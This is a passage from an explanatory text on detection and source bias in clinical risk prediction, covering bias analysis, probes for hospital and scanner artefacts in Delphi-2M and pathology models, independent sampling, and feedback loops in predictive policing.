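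If the true risk is the same in every state, the recorded ratio equals the ratio of the two detection probabilities. Sharvit and Mandel simulated four detection patterns, comparing people in state 1 with people in state 5.

| Detection probability, from state 1 to state 5 | Recorded ratio if the true ratio is 1 | Recorded ratio if the true ratio is 3.0 (rare event) | Recorded ratio if the true ratio is 1.55 (common event) |
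|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 1.25 |
| 0.40, 0.375, 0.35, 0.325, 0.30 | 1.33 | 3.87 | 1.65 |
| 0.65, 0.45, 0.30, 0.22, 0.13 | 5.00 | 14.4 | 6.01 |
| 0.85, 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 17.0 | 48.7 | 20.2 |

The detection probabilities in every row average 0.35 when each state has equal weight. But when the true risk is 1% in every state, almost all events occur in state 5, because almost everyone is in that state, and detection there is lowest in the uneven patterns. The share of all events detected therefore falls from 35% in the first row to 30%, 13% and 5% in the others. The false ratios of 1.33, 5 and 17 are unaffected because they depend only on the first and last numbers in each row.

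In the first row, detection is equal but incomplete, and the true effects look weaker because people with a hidden history end up in the comparison group. The effect shrinks more when the history is more common, which is why the common event in the table loses more of its effect than the rare one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 men have a relative who really had a disease. Their own risk is 6%, compared with 3% for the other 9,000, so the true ratio is 2. If half of the relatives' cases were never diagnosed, 500 of the higher-risk men move into the group with no known history. That group's average risk rises to (500 × 6% + 9,000 × 3%) / 9,500 = 3.16%, and the ratio falls to 1.9. If 5,000 of the men had an affected relative, the ratio would fall to 1.5.

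The model's general formula combines both distortions:

recorded ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × (average true risk with a known history) / (average true risk without a known history).

Extra testing of people with a known history raises the first factor, while hidden histories lower the second. Sharvit and Mandel prove that in the two-state version, where people either have a recent history or don't, the two errors cancel at exactly one level of extra detection, which depends on the true risks. Suppose doctors detect 38% of events in people without a known history. If the true risks are 3% with a recent history and 1% without, the errors cancel when doctors detect 38.5% of events in people with a known history. If the risks are 70% and 50%, they cancel at 46%. A reviewer who doesn't know the true risks therefore cannot tell whether the errors have cancelled.

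### Family history of prostate cancer

Sharvit and Mandel also use the two-state model in reverse to find the true ratio that would produce a published one. Their example uses a 1996 study by Lesko and colleagues, in which men who reported prostate cancer in a father or brother had 2.3 times the odds of the disease (95% interval 1.7 to 3.3). They treat this odds ratio as a risk ratio because the assumed risk is low. The other inputs come from different sources.

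| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without a recent family history | 3% | Autopsies found unnoticed prostate cancer in 29% of men in their sixties |
| Detection without a known family history | 0.38 | Share of men aged 55 to 69 who have a PSA test, the usual screening blood test, in a year |
| Detection with a known family history | 0.52 | Men with a family history had about 1.8 times the odds of ever having had a PSA test |

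The last figure requires converting probability to odds and back. A probability of 0.38 corresponds to odds of 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.61. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 1.10, or a probability of 0.52.

With these inputs, the implied true ratio is about 1.69, with an interval of 1.24 to 2.46. Dividing by the detection ratio gives nearly the same answer. The detection ratio is 0.52 / 0.38 = 1.37, so the implied true ratio is 2.3 / 1.37 = 1.68, with limits of 1.7 / 1.37 = 1.24 and 3.3 / 1.37 = 2.41.

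The answers are close because hidden histories are rare in this version of the model. At the implied true ratio, about 1.2% of men have a known history and 1.9% a hidden one, and the hidden histories raise the average risk in the comparison group only from 3% to 3.04%. Hidden histories are probably more common in reality, because the two-state model counts a history only if the event occurred in the previous interval, here one year, whereas real family histories build up over decades. If 30% of men had a father or brother with the cancer, and 38% of those men knew about it, about a fifth of the comparison group would have a hidden history and the implied true ratio would be about 2. This calculation is one reason to be cautious about the example, which Sharvit and Mandel present as an illustration and not as an estimate of the real effect.

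The interval of 1.24 to 2.46 reflects only the random error in Lesko and colleagues' study and treats the other inputs as exact. When Sharvit and Mandel varied the yearly risk from 2% to 4% and detection without a known history from 0.33 to 0.43, the interval widened to between 1.07 and 2.79. They kept detection with a known history at 0.52. A reviewer could reasonably vary it too, keeping the odds ratio for testing at 1.8. Simple division then gives about 1.19 to 2.46, so the width also depends on whether the inputs vary together.

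*Familial risks in prostate cancer between brothers and half-brothers* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from actual diagnoses. In Swedish records, men with one affected brother had 2.23 times the expected rate of prostate cancer. The ratio was 3.4 within a year of the brother's diagnosis, when many families would be arranging tests, and 2.06 after seven years or more. Hemminki and colleagues consider 2.06 the least biased figure. It is higher than 1.69 but within Sharvit and Mandel's interval.

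The later figure may be wrong in either direction. Some brothers probably continue to have extra tests after seven years, which would inflate it. Early testing also finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared later, which would lower it. However, half-brothers, who share about half as many genes as full brothers, had about half as much excess risk after seven years (54% compared with 106%). This suggests that much of the remaining association is genetic. There were only 159 cases among half-brothers in that period, so the match between excess risk and shared genes may be partly chance.

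### Why records alone cannot give the answer

None of these calculations recovers p from the records. Suppose 2.3% of people with a predictor and 1.0% of people without it have a recorded diagnosis. All four explanations below produce exactly those percentages.

| Detection with predictor | Detection without predictor | True risk with predictor | True risk without predictor | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
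| 50% | 50% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 2.3 |
| 52% | 38% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 1.7 |
| 87% | 38% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| 38% | 52% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 3.1 |

As in the two-group example, the records cannot show which row is right, however many patients they cover. Adding predictors doesn't help either, because it divides people into more groups, and each new group adds one recorded risk but two unknowns.

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues note that data can sometimes rule out some combinations of inputs. Here, no probability can exceed 100%, so the true risk must be at least as high as the recorded risk. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere between 0.023 and 100.

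Researchers need outside information to narrow this range. A negative control can provide a rough estimate of the detection ratio. Researchers can also measure detection directly if they find a setting where everyone gets the same test.

*Evaluating the Ascertainment Bias of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu, Anzai and Nishiura, 2026) uses Covid-19 test results from Japanese airports, which tested all arriving passengers. It compares infection rates among foreign travellers from 25 countries with the rates implied by official case counts in those countries. Infections among travellers were 1.76 times as common as the official counts implied for high-income countries, 25.71 times for upper-middle-income countries and 24.38 times for lower-middle-income countries. If travellers were typical of their countries, the official counts captured about 57% of infections in high-income countries and 4% in the other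 two groups.

Travellers were somewhat atypical, because sick people may have cancelled their trips and foreign visitors had to show a recent negative test. Both would mean that true detection was even lower than these figures. Liu and colleagues also note that pre-departure testing was least effective in lower-middle-income countries. More infected people from those countries may have reached Japan as a result, which would exaggerate the difference in detection. But the gap between 57% and 4% is so large that this probably explains only part of it.

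Another approach is to add assumptions about how risk and reporting vary. Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, address the same problem, that infinitely many pairs of true count and reporting rate fit one reported count. They assume that reporting rates are similar in neighbouring or otherwise similar areas, and that true counts follow a regression on known features of each area. Under further conditions, these assumptions give a single answer.

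One of those conditions is that the regression has no constant term. With a constant, the model would fit equally well if the true count were doubled and the reporting rate halved everywhere. Most regressions have a constant, so leaving it out is a strong assumption about the overall number of incidents. The assumptions also affect comparisons between areas. If reporting falls gradually as poverty rises, and poverty is one of the features in the regression, the method tends to attribute the resulting drop in reports to fewer true incidents.

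### How inputs can be chosen to suit a conclusion

An analyst can't check most of the inputs against the records, and so has a lot of freedom in choosing them. The table applies simple division to the prostate example, keeping detection at 0.38 for men without a known family history.

| Assumed detection with a known family history | Implied true ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 2.30 | 1.70 to 3.30 |
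| 0.45 | 1.94 | 1.44 to 2.79 |
| 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.41 |
| 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.08 to 2.09 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.92 to 1.79 |

An analyst could choose 0.45 to keep family history as a strong predictor or 0.70 to dismiss it, and could probably find a study to support either value.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as detection. Sharvit and Mandel use PSA testing as a stand-in, but some prostate cancers are diagnosed from symptoms, without screening. If doctors found 30% of cancers that way in both groups, and only PSA testing could find the rest, detection would be 66% with a known family history and 57% without, using the same PSA testing figures. The detection ratio would fall from 1.37 to 1.17, and the implied true ratio would rise to 1.96.

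To avoid relying on one set of inputs, many analysts use probabilistic analysis, which assigns each input a range of values and repeats the calculation thousands of times. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident that the detection ratio is between 1.1 and 1.7, with values near 1.37 the most likely. Combining this with the random error in the original 2.3 gives an interval of about 1.13 to 2.50, slightly wider than before. A range of 1.3 to 1.45 would have barely widened the interval. An overconfident analyst can therefore get an interval that is too narrow, even though the method looks thorough.

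Correcting one problem and ignoring the others can also mislead. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* that researchers often leave their assumptions unstated and analyse only some of the possible biases. They recommend listing every assumption, drawing a diagram of how each could fail, and correcting for all the resulting biases together. In the prostate example, correcting only for extra testing gives 1.68, but also allowing for many hidden family histories raises the estimate back to about 2.

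A reviewer can ask the analyst to fix the inputs before calculating the result, give a source for each one, and show the result across the whole plausible range. It also helps if the person choosing the range knows how the clinic tests patients and hasn't seen the recorded ratio. The reviewer can often repeat the calculation without access to patient records. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* did this for reported links between two pesticides and cancer, using only the published results.

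### Tipping points and E-values

A tipping-point analysis finds how uneven detection would have to be to change the conclusion, so the reviewer doesn't have to choose a single input. In the prostate example, detection with a known family history would have to reach 0.38 × 2.3 = 0.87 to explain the whole association, but only 0.38 × 1.7 = 0.65 for the interval to include 1. The reviewer then judges whether detection could plausibly be that high, which is easier than estimating its exact value but still requires knowing how doctors test patients.

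The E-value is a similar measure for confounding. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the predictor and the outcome to explain away an association. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations* gives the formula for a recorded ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 2.3, the E-value is 2.3 + √(2.3 × 1.3) = 4.03, but a detection ratio of 2.3 would be enough to produce the same association. A confounder acts through its links with both the predictor and the outcome, and its effect on the recorded ratio is weaker than either link, while uneven detection multiplies that ratio directly. VanderWeele and Li give the example of a ratio of 1.1, for which the E-value is 1.43 but the detection ratio required is only 1.1.

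A high E-value is therefore not evidence against detection bias. It also matters less for prediction than for causal questions, as the example of people who carry lighters showed.

If several biases are possible, their effects can multiply. Suppose confounding could inflate a ratio by a factor of up to 1.3 and uneven detection by up to 1.4. Together they could inflate it by a factor of up to 1.82, and correcting for that much bias would reduce a ratio of 2.3 to 1.26. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends this calculation to confounding, selection and misclassification together. Such limits describe the worst case for the assumed inputs, not the most likely one. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) recommends using them only for a quick first look, followed by a full probabilistic analysis.

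Tipping points can also be calculated when the outcome affects how people report the predictor. VanderWeele and Li discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which those with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression (95% interval 1.03 to 2.22). The women described their support when their depression was assessed, so depression may have influenced their answers. Under further assumptions about the errors, depression would have to change the odds of reporting poor support by a factor of at least 1.51 to explain the whole association. A factor of 1.03 would be enough for the interval to include 1.

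## Checking whether predictors reveal the source, site or period of the data

A predictor can work because it reveals which hospital, register or period a record came from. A reviewer can test for this by trying to predict the source from the recommended predictors.

### The procedure

1. List the labels that describe where and when each record arose, such as hospital, department, scanner, software, register and month.
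2. Train a simple classifier to predict each label from the recommended predictors or, if the model works with embeddings, from those. Researchers call this a probe. Score it on patients it has not seen, and compare it with always guessing the most common label. If one scanner produced 80% of the images, guessing is right 80% of the time.
3. Try to predict the outcome from the label alone.
4. Calculate each predictor's association with the outcome, and the full model's AUROC, within each source. Compare these with the figures for the pooled data.
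5. Train the model without one site, test it on that site, and repeat this for every site. Then train on earlier years and test on later ones.
6. Plot the recorded outcome and each predictor by month, and mark the dates when a test, guideline or coding system changed.

In the earlier example of two hospitals with different file formats, the format identifies the hospital for 90% of patients. It predicts disease with an AUROC of 0.67 in the pooled data but 0.50 within each hospital. An ordinary held-out test set also mixes the two hospitals, so the AUROC there would be about 0.67 too. At a third hospital that uses one format for everyone, it would be 0.50.

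A predictor can reveal the source and still predict the target. For example, chemotherapy codes identify a cancer hospital, but they also predict infections among that hospital's patients. A predictor's association with the target within each source therefore matters more than the probe's accuracy at identifying the source. A low probe score covers only the labels that someone recorded. With five hospitals, holding out one at a time yields only five scores, and each score also depends on how sick that hospital's patients are.

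### How missing sources affected Delphi-2M

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M, a disease-forecasting model, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to predict sequences of diagnoses instead of words. The model estimates a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses, their age at each one, and basic facts such as sex and smoking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010.

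UK Biobank compiles diagnoses from questionnaires, general practitioners (GPs), hospitals, and cancer and death registers. Delphi-2M's inputs did not include the source of each diagnosis. But some diseases appear almost entirely in one source, so the diagnosis code often reveals its source.

To look for source effects, Shmatko and colleagues calculated what share of each disease's records came from hospitals. They then compared the disease's predicted rate in people with and without other hospital records. For diseases recorded only in hospital, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, it was eight times higher.

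Missing sources can create a pattern like this even without a biological link. According to *Role of primary and secondary care data in atrial fibrillation ascertainment*, UK Biobank has hospital records for all participants but GP records for only 230,060 of them. Suppose a dataset has GP records for 10,000 of its 20,000 people, and 90% of those 10,000 have at least one earlier GP code. Everyone in the dataset has a 2% risk of developing a disease that only GPs record, whatever their earlier codes.

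| | At least one earlier GP code | No earlier GP code |
|---|---|---|
| People with GP records | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People without GP records | 0 | 10,000 |
| New diagnoses in the data | 180 | 20 |
| Recorded risk | 2.0% | 0.18% |

The recorded risk ratio is 11, although the true ratio is 1. An earlier GP code mainly shows that the project received that person's GP records.

This explanation suits GP diseases better than hospital diseases, because UK Biobank has hospital records for all participants, although the records do not cover everyone's whole life. Delphi-2M's training histories start at birth, and participants were born between the 1930s and the early 1970s, long before most hospitals kept computerised records. A history may have no hospital code because the person was never admitted, or because they were admitted in a period that the hospital data do not cover.

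Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations appear to be artefacts, but say others may reflect real groups of diseases or the usual route to a diagnosis. The association between hospital records and septicaemia is plausibly partly real. People who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, and surgery and catheters can let bacteria into the blood. Someone with a hospital record therefore probably has a higher risk of septicaemia, though not necessarily eight times higher.

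GP records allow a cleaner test. *Associations between multimorbidity and adverse health outcomes in UK Biobank* explains that the availability of these records depended on the GP practice's software, not on the participant. People with GP records also resembled the whole cohort in age, sex, lifestyle and self-reported illness, so their true disease rates should be similar. A reviewer could therefore compare Delphi-2M's predictions for participants with and without GP records, and treat a large difference for diseases recorded only in GP records as an artefact.

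This comparison would not work for deaths. *Robustly measuring multimorbidity using disparate linked datasets* excluded one set of English GP records because it included only participants who were still alive when the data were extracted. A model trained on that set could therefore learn that a GP code for hay fever protects against death.

Many cases are also missed when GP records are missing. *Incorporating polygenic risk into the Leicester Risk Assessment score* cites a validation study in which only 41% of people with a GP diagnosis of type 2 diabetes also had one in their hospital records. In *Assessing the importance of primary care diagnoses in the UK Biobank*, adding GP data roughly doubled the number of new cases of three conditions that GPs usually diagnose. The main established risk factors were apparent with or without the GP data. This is more reassuring for predictors that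 UK Biobank measured in everyone, such as body mass, than for predictors that are themselves GP codes, because those codes are missing for the same people as the outcome.

Tomas Fitzgerald, one of Delphi-2M's developers, said the source effect might make the model less general but "actually helps the model to be better at predicting" (Borfitz, 2025, *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk*). The effect helps to forecast what will appear in UK Biobank, but not to estimate a patient's real risk of septicaemia.

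### What the Danish test showed

Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M on later UK data and on Danish data, without retraining it.

| | Later UK test | Danish test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 471,057 UK Biobank participants | 1.93 million residents aged 50 to 80 |
| Histories used | Up to mid-2020 | Up to the start of 2016 |
| Diagnoses predicted | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 2017 |
| Average AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 |

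The two tests are comparable because both left a year between the last input and the first outcome. Delphi-2M's better-known average of 0.76 comes from predicting a person's next diagnosis with no such gap, so comparing it with 0.67 would exaggerate the drop. The UK test held out a period, but most of its participants were also in the training data, whereas the Danish test held out a whole country.

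A drop of 0.02 is good evidence that many of the patterns are not specific to UK Biobank. Some of the drop may be due to the Danish data's lack of information on smoking, alcohol and weight rather than to the change of source. But the result is little help in judging the hospital effect. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, so a disease counted as an outcome only if a hospital recorded it. If Delphi-2M has learned that people with hospital codes will acquire more hospital codes, that rule should work well in Denmark too. In both countries, patients also usually need a GP's referral to see a hospital specialist.

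Groups A and B from the first example show why shared habits matter. The model ranks A above B only because doctors at the original site found 80% of A's cases and 40% of B's. The table gives the AUROC of this ranking at three possible new sites.

| Detection at the new site, A and B | AUROC against the new site's records |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.58 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.50 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.42 |

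Sites with the same testing habits would all appear to confirm the predictor, even if it reflected those habits rather than the target. A site with similar patients but different testing habits is therefore a better test than a distant site with the same habits.

AUROC also doesn't detect errors that affect everyone equally, such as an estimate for septicaemia that is ten times too high for every Danish patient. Averages can hide problems too. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were generally easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76, but performance could still drop sharply for a few of them. A reviewer who doubts one predictor should compare its association with the disease in the two countries, not the average score for 796 diagnoses.

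### Changes over time

A period can act as a source, just as a hospital can. Suppose a new blood test doubles the recorded risk of a disease from 1% to 2%, while the true risk stays constant. In the same year, clinics start using a new intake form, and the share of patients with one rises from 10% to 50%. With 10,000 patients in each period, the recorded risk across both periods combined is 1.83% among patients with the form and 1.36% among the rest. The form appears to raise the risk by 35%, although it makes no difference within either period.

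Rieckmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning models aimed at identifying risk factors for reducing morbidity*, discuss this problem using simulations and data from Guinea-Bissau. They note that many machine-learning studies of risk factors neither adjust for calendar time nor mention it, and that changes in surveillance and diagnosis can lead people to put resources into ineffective interventions. In the example, adding the period to the model would remove the false association.

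Holding out later years can reveal such changes, but the choice of score matters. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. AUROCs did not differ significantly from year to year, but calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, shifted for sepsis and delirium. It did not shift for kidney injury.

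One possible reason is that the sepsis and delirium labels were discharge codes, which depend on coding habits, while the kidney labels followed fixed clinical criteria. Kidney injury was also about ten times as common, which makes its calibration easier to measure. The shifts did not change how useful the models were for decisions, by the measure Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used. However, they chose the training years partly to avoid periods when mislabelling had distorted the number of cases. That is sensible when building a model, but a reviewer looking for collection effects would learn most from those periods.

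The true rate of a chronic disease seldom changes much within a month, so a sudden step in recorded cases on the date of a new test or code suggests a change in detection. The Danish register used an older disease classification before 1995 and changed its reporting system in 2019, so a reviewer would mark both dates. Shmatko and colleagues' data stop around 2019. A gradual change in detection is harder to spot. If hospitals adopt a new test over five years, the plot shows a slope that could equally be a real rise in disease.

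Shmatko and colleagues, who developed Delphi-2M, found that the recorded death rate jumps from zero when participants join UK Biobank, because the study could recruit only living people. Smoking, alcohol use and body mass were first recorded at the same moment, so a model could attribute the jump to the presence of these entries, whatever their values. They moved the entries to random times, from 20 years before enrolment to 40 years after it. This separated the entries from the jump, but they note that it probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight in the model.

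### Hospitals and scanners in medical images

Images contain many traces of their source that people overlook. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital had taken a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than others, so identifying the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia. The networks were often less accurate at hospitals outside the training data. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to detect Covid-19 on X-rays relied partly on text markers and the patient's position.

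Those networks learned one task from fairly small datasets. Foundation models learn general features from very large collections of images and then serve as the basis for many smaller models, so they might be expected to do better. The most evidence comes from pathology, where the images show thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the tissue differently, and these differences are visible in the image.

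de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches. The patches covered five types of cancer and five medical centres, with 100 patches for each available combination. This balance prevents a common centre or cancer from dominating the result. They took each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's embedding, and calculated

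robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

An index above 1 means that the embedding groups patches more by cancer type than by centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a probe on its embedding identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. An index near 1 is not reassuring in itself, because an embedding with no information about either would also score about 1 in this dataset.

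Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, repeated this test on a larger scale. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models they tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, reports that the models' features identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports PathoROB index scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model reaching full robustness, and notes that models with more training data tended to score higher. Kömen and colleagues explain that the training method is designed to capture any difference between images, so it also captures differences in staining and scanning.

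Scanners can also be identified from new patients' slides. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, trained a probe to identify five scanners in one collection of bowel cancer slides and tested it on another. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 100% for all eight foundation models, so it had learned something general about the scanners rather than quirks of particular slides.

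*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a probe on chest X-ray embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy. Random guessing would identify the institution about 3% of the time, though the right comparison is with always guessing the largest institution. Chest X-ray models therefore still encode the source of an image eight years after Zech and colleagues' finding.

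### Testing whether a model uses the source

A probe can show that an embedding contains information about the source, but not that a disease model built on the embedding uses it. Henriksen and colleagues also measured how much the scanner affected predictions, so their results make the difference clear.

They built models to predict survival in bowel cancer, then applied them to two tissue slices from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one slice, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines. Predictions for the same patient should hardly change between images if they don't depend on technical differences. The last column shows how often two images of the same patient received the same classification.

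| Foundation model | Scanner identified correctly | Relative variation in a patient's score | Same classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibou-L | 98.6% | 0.52 | About 80% |
| Phikon-v2 | 100% | 0.45 | About 86% |
| Six others | 99.2% or more | About 0.25 | 90% to 93% |

The probe was least accurate on Hibou-L, yet Hibou-L produced the least stable predictions. Henriksen and colleagues then retrained the survival models with a penalty for giving different results for the same tissue. The variation fell below 0.1 for six of the foundation models and below 0.2 for the other two, and accuracy stayed similar or improved. The foundation models were unchanged, so they encoded the scanner as strongly as before, but the new survival models used that information much less.

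Rescanning the same slice on another machine is the most convincing test of this kind, because only the scanner changes. Comparing the British and Norwegian slices gives slightly weaker evidence, because two slices of one tumour differ a little in their biology.

When rescanning is impossible, a reviewer can check whether a model's errors are linked to the centre that supplied the data. In de Jong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of the closest patches that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to the wrong cancer type for Phikon-v2 came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with about one in five expected by chance. BIFOLD describes a more serious case, in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

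Another approach is to remove the source information and see whether the predictions improve on data from other centres. Kömen and colleagues tried this by standardising the image colours and adjusting the embeddings for differences between centres. Errors fell considerably but did not disappear, which suggests that the models had been using information about the centre. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used pairs of rescans to estimate the shift that each scanner causes. Correcting for it reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16% to 39%, so most of the difference remained. If one centre treats more advanced cancers, erasing every trace of the centre may also erase some information about the disease.

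Step 3 can sometimes answer the question with less work, because a source that does not predict the outcome cannot explain a model's accuracy. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used this argument in a study of breast cancer slides from 284 patients. The embedding predicted the activity of immune genes with a correlation of 0.56, while technical facts about the slides gave a correlation of about zero. Scanner effects therefore could not explain the result, at least to the extent that the recorded technical facts captured them. Counting the cells of each type gave 0.52, so a much simpler measurement could provide most of what the embedding added.

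Similar tests work for coded records. Shmatko and colleagues masked individual codes in people's histories and measured how Delphi-2M's predictions changed. Diseases that came mainly from one source had more influence on other diseases from that source. The test shows that the model uses the codes, but not why, because diseases that hospitals diagnose also share medical causes.

A reviewer could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a code for a harmless condition to a patient's history. A crooked nasal septum, for example, often enters the data through a hospital operation and has no obvious connection with septicaemia. If adding its code several years before the prediction sharply raises the estimated rate of septicaemia, and adding a code for an equally harmless condition from a GP record does not, the model is probably responding to the presence of hospital records. The gap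 matters because an operation carries a small risk of infection in the following weeks.

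## Finding out the outcome independently of who was suspected

The checks described so far all rely on data that the collection process has already shaped. To avoid this, a researcher can choose people at random and determine the outcome in the same way for all of them, whether or not anyone suspected the condition. If a predictor still works in this sample, uneven detection in ordinary practice does not explain its success.

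### Drawing the sample

1. List everyone to whom the model would apply, including people with few or no records.
2. Choose people at random and write down each person's chance of selection.
3. Give everyone the same test. Whoever reads the results should not know the predictors or any earlier diagnosis.
4. Compare the outcomes of people with and without the predictor.
5. Check which of the cases the ordinary records already contained. Their share in each group is a direct estimate of the detection probability p.

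Groups A and B in the earlier example both have a true risk of 2%, so a sample of 2,300 people from each would contain about 46 cases per group. The ordinary records would include about 37 of the cases from A but only about 18 of those from B. The sample would therefore show that the groups have the same risk and that the records differ because they miss more of the cases in B.

Random selection helps much less if many people decline to take part. People who avoid doctors may also avoid the researcher, and the sample would then miss the same people as the records do. Researchers can check for this by comparing the later death rates of participants and refusers, since death registers cover both.

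### How many people to test

With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₀(1 − q₀)] / (q₁ − q₀)²,

where q₁ and q₀ are the true risks with and without the predictor. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For true risks of 4% and 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

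| True risks | People per group | Expected cases, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 48 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 68 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 | 191 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 70 |
| 0.02% and 0.04% | 118,000 | 71 |

Detecting a doubled risk takes about 70 cases when the condition is uncommon, so a condition that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many people. In the airport tests that Liu and colleagues analysed, for example, Japan tested 94,848 travellers from high-income countries and found 243 infections, or about one in 390.

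A simple random sample is wasteful when few people have the predictor. If 5% of the population has it, distinguishing a 4% outcome rate among those people from a 2% rate among everyone else takes a sample of about 15,500, because only about 770 people in the sample would have the predictor. Choosing 1,140 people with the predictor and 1,140 without it gives the same power with 2,280 tests.

Sampling within risk strata (groups of people with similar expected risk) can further reduce the number of people who need testing. Suppose that among people over 70, the true risks are 20% with the predictor and 10% without it. Testing about 200 people with the predictor and 200 without it would be enough, but the result would apply only to people over 70. To cover everyone, the researcher also tests a smaller share of younger people and weights the results. If the sample includes 1 in 10 older people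 and 1 in 100 younger people, each older person counts as 10 and each younger person as 100.

A single case among the younger people then adds 100 to the estimated total, which makes that total imprecise. Leaving out the low-risk stratum would be worse, especially if the strata come from the model under review, because the sample would then exclude the cases that the model misses.

### When the model directs the looking

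An independent sample matters most when a model's predictions determine where people look next. The labels are then selective, as in the bail example, and the developer may retrain the model on data that its own predictions helped produce.

The best-studied case is predictive policing, which uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, a US company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, divided cities into boxes 500 feet square and told officers which ones to visit in each shift. Its published formula for the predicted rate of crime in a box at time t is

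λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is a constant background rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime. Each record raises the predicted rate by an amount that depends on θ and ω and fades at a speed that depends on ω. The formula has no term for how much time officers spent in the box.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016, reprinted by the AI Incident Database), Lum and Isaac applied this algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm mostly selected the areas with many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of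 white residents, although the survey implied that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those crimes to its data each day. Over the simulated year, the gap in predicted crime between the targeted boxes and the rest kept growing. Because the 20% was assumed, this part of the study cannot show how much extra crime real patrols discover.

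Critics of Lum and Isaac's Oakland study objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests, that people do not always take drugs at home, and that the company did not predict drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* gives Lum's replies. The Oakland data did include reports that led to no arrest, and about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys measure it independently of the police. Lum adds that the feedback loop can begin with accurate records, which become unrepresentative once patrols find extra crime in the places a model selects.

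Even with these replies, the survey comparison is limited because Lum and Isaac applied national patterns of drug use to Oakland's population instead of surveying its residents. Real local differences could be larger than their map suggests, though they are unlikely to approach a factor of 200.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. It distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. In its simplest model, one officer covers neighbourhoods A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

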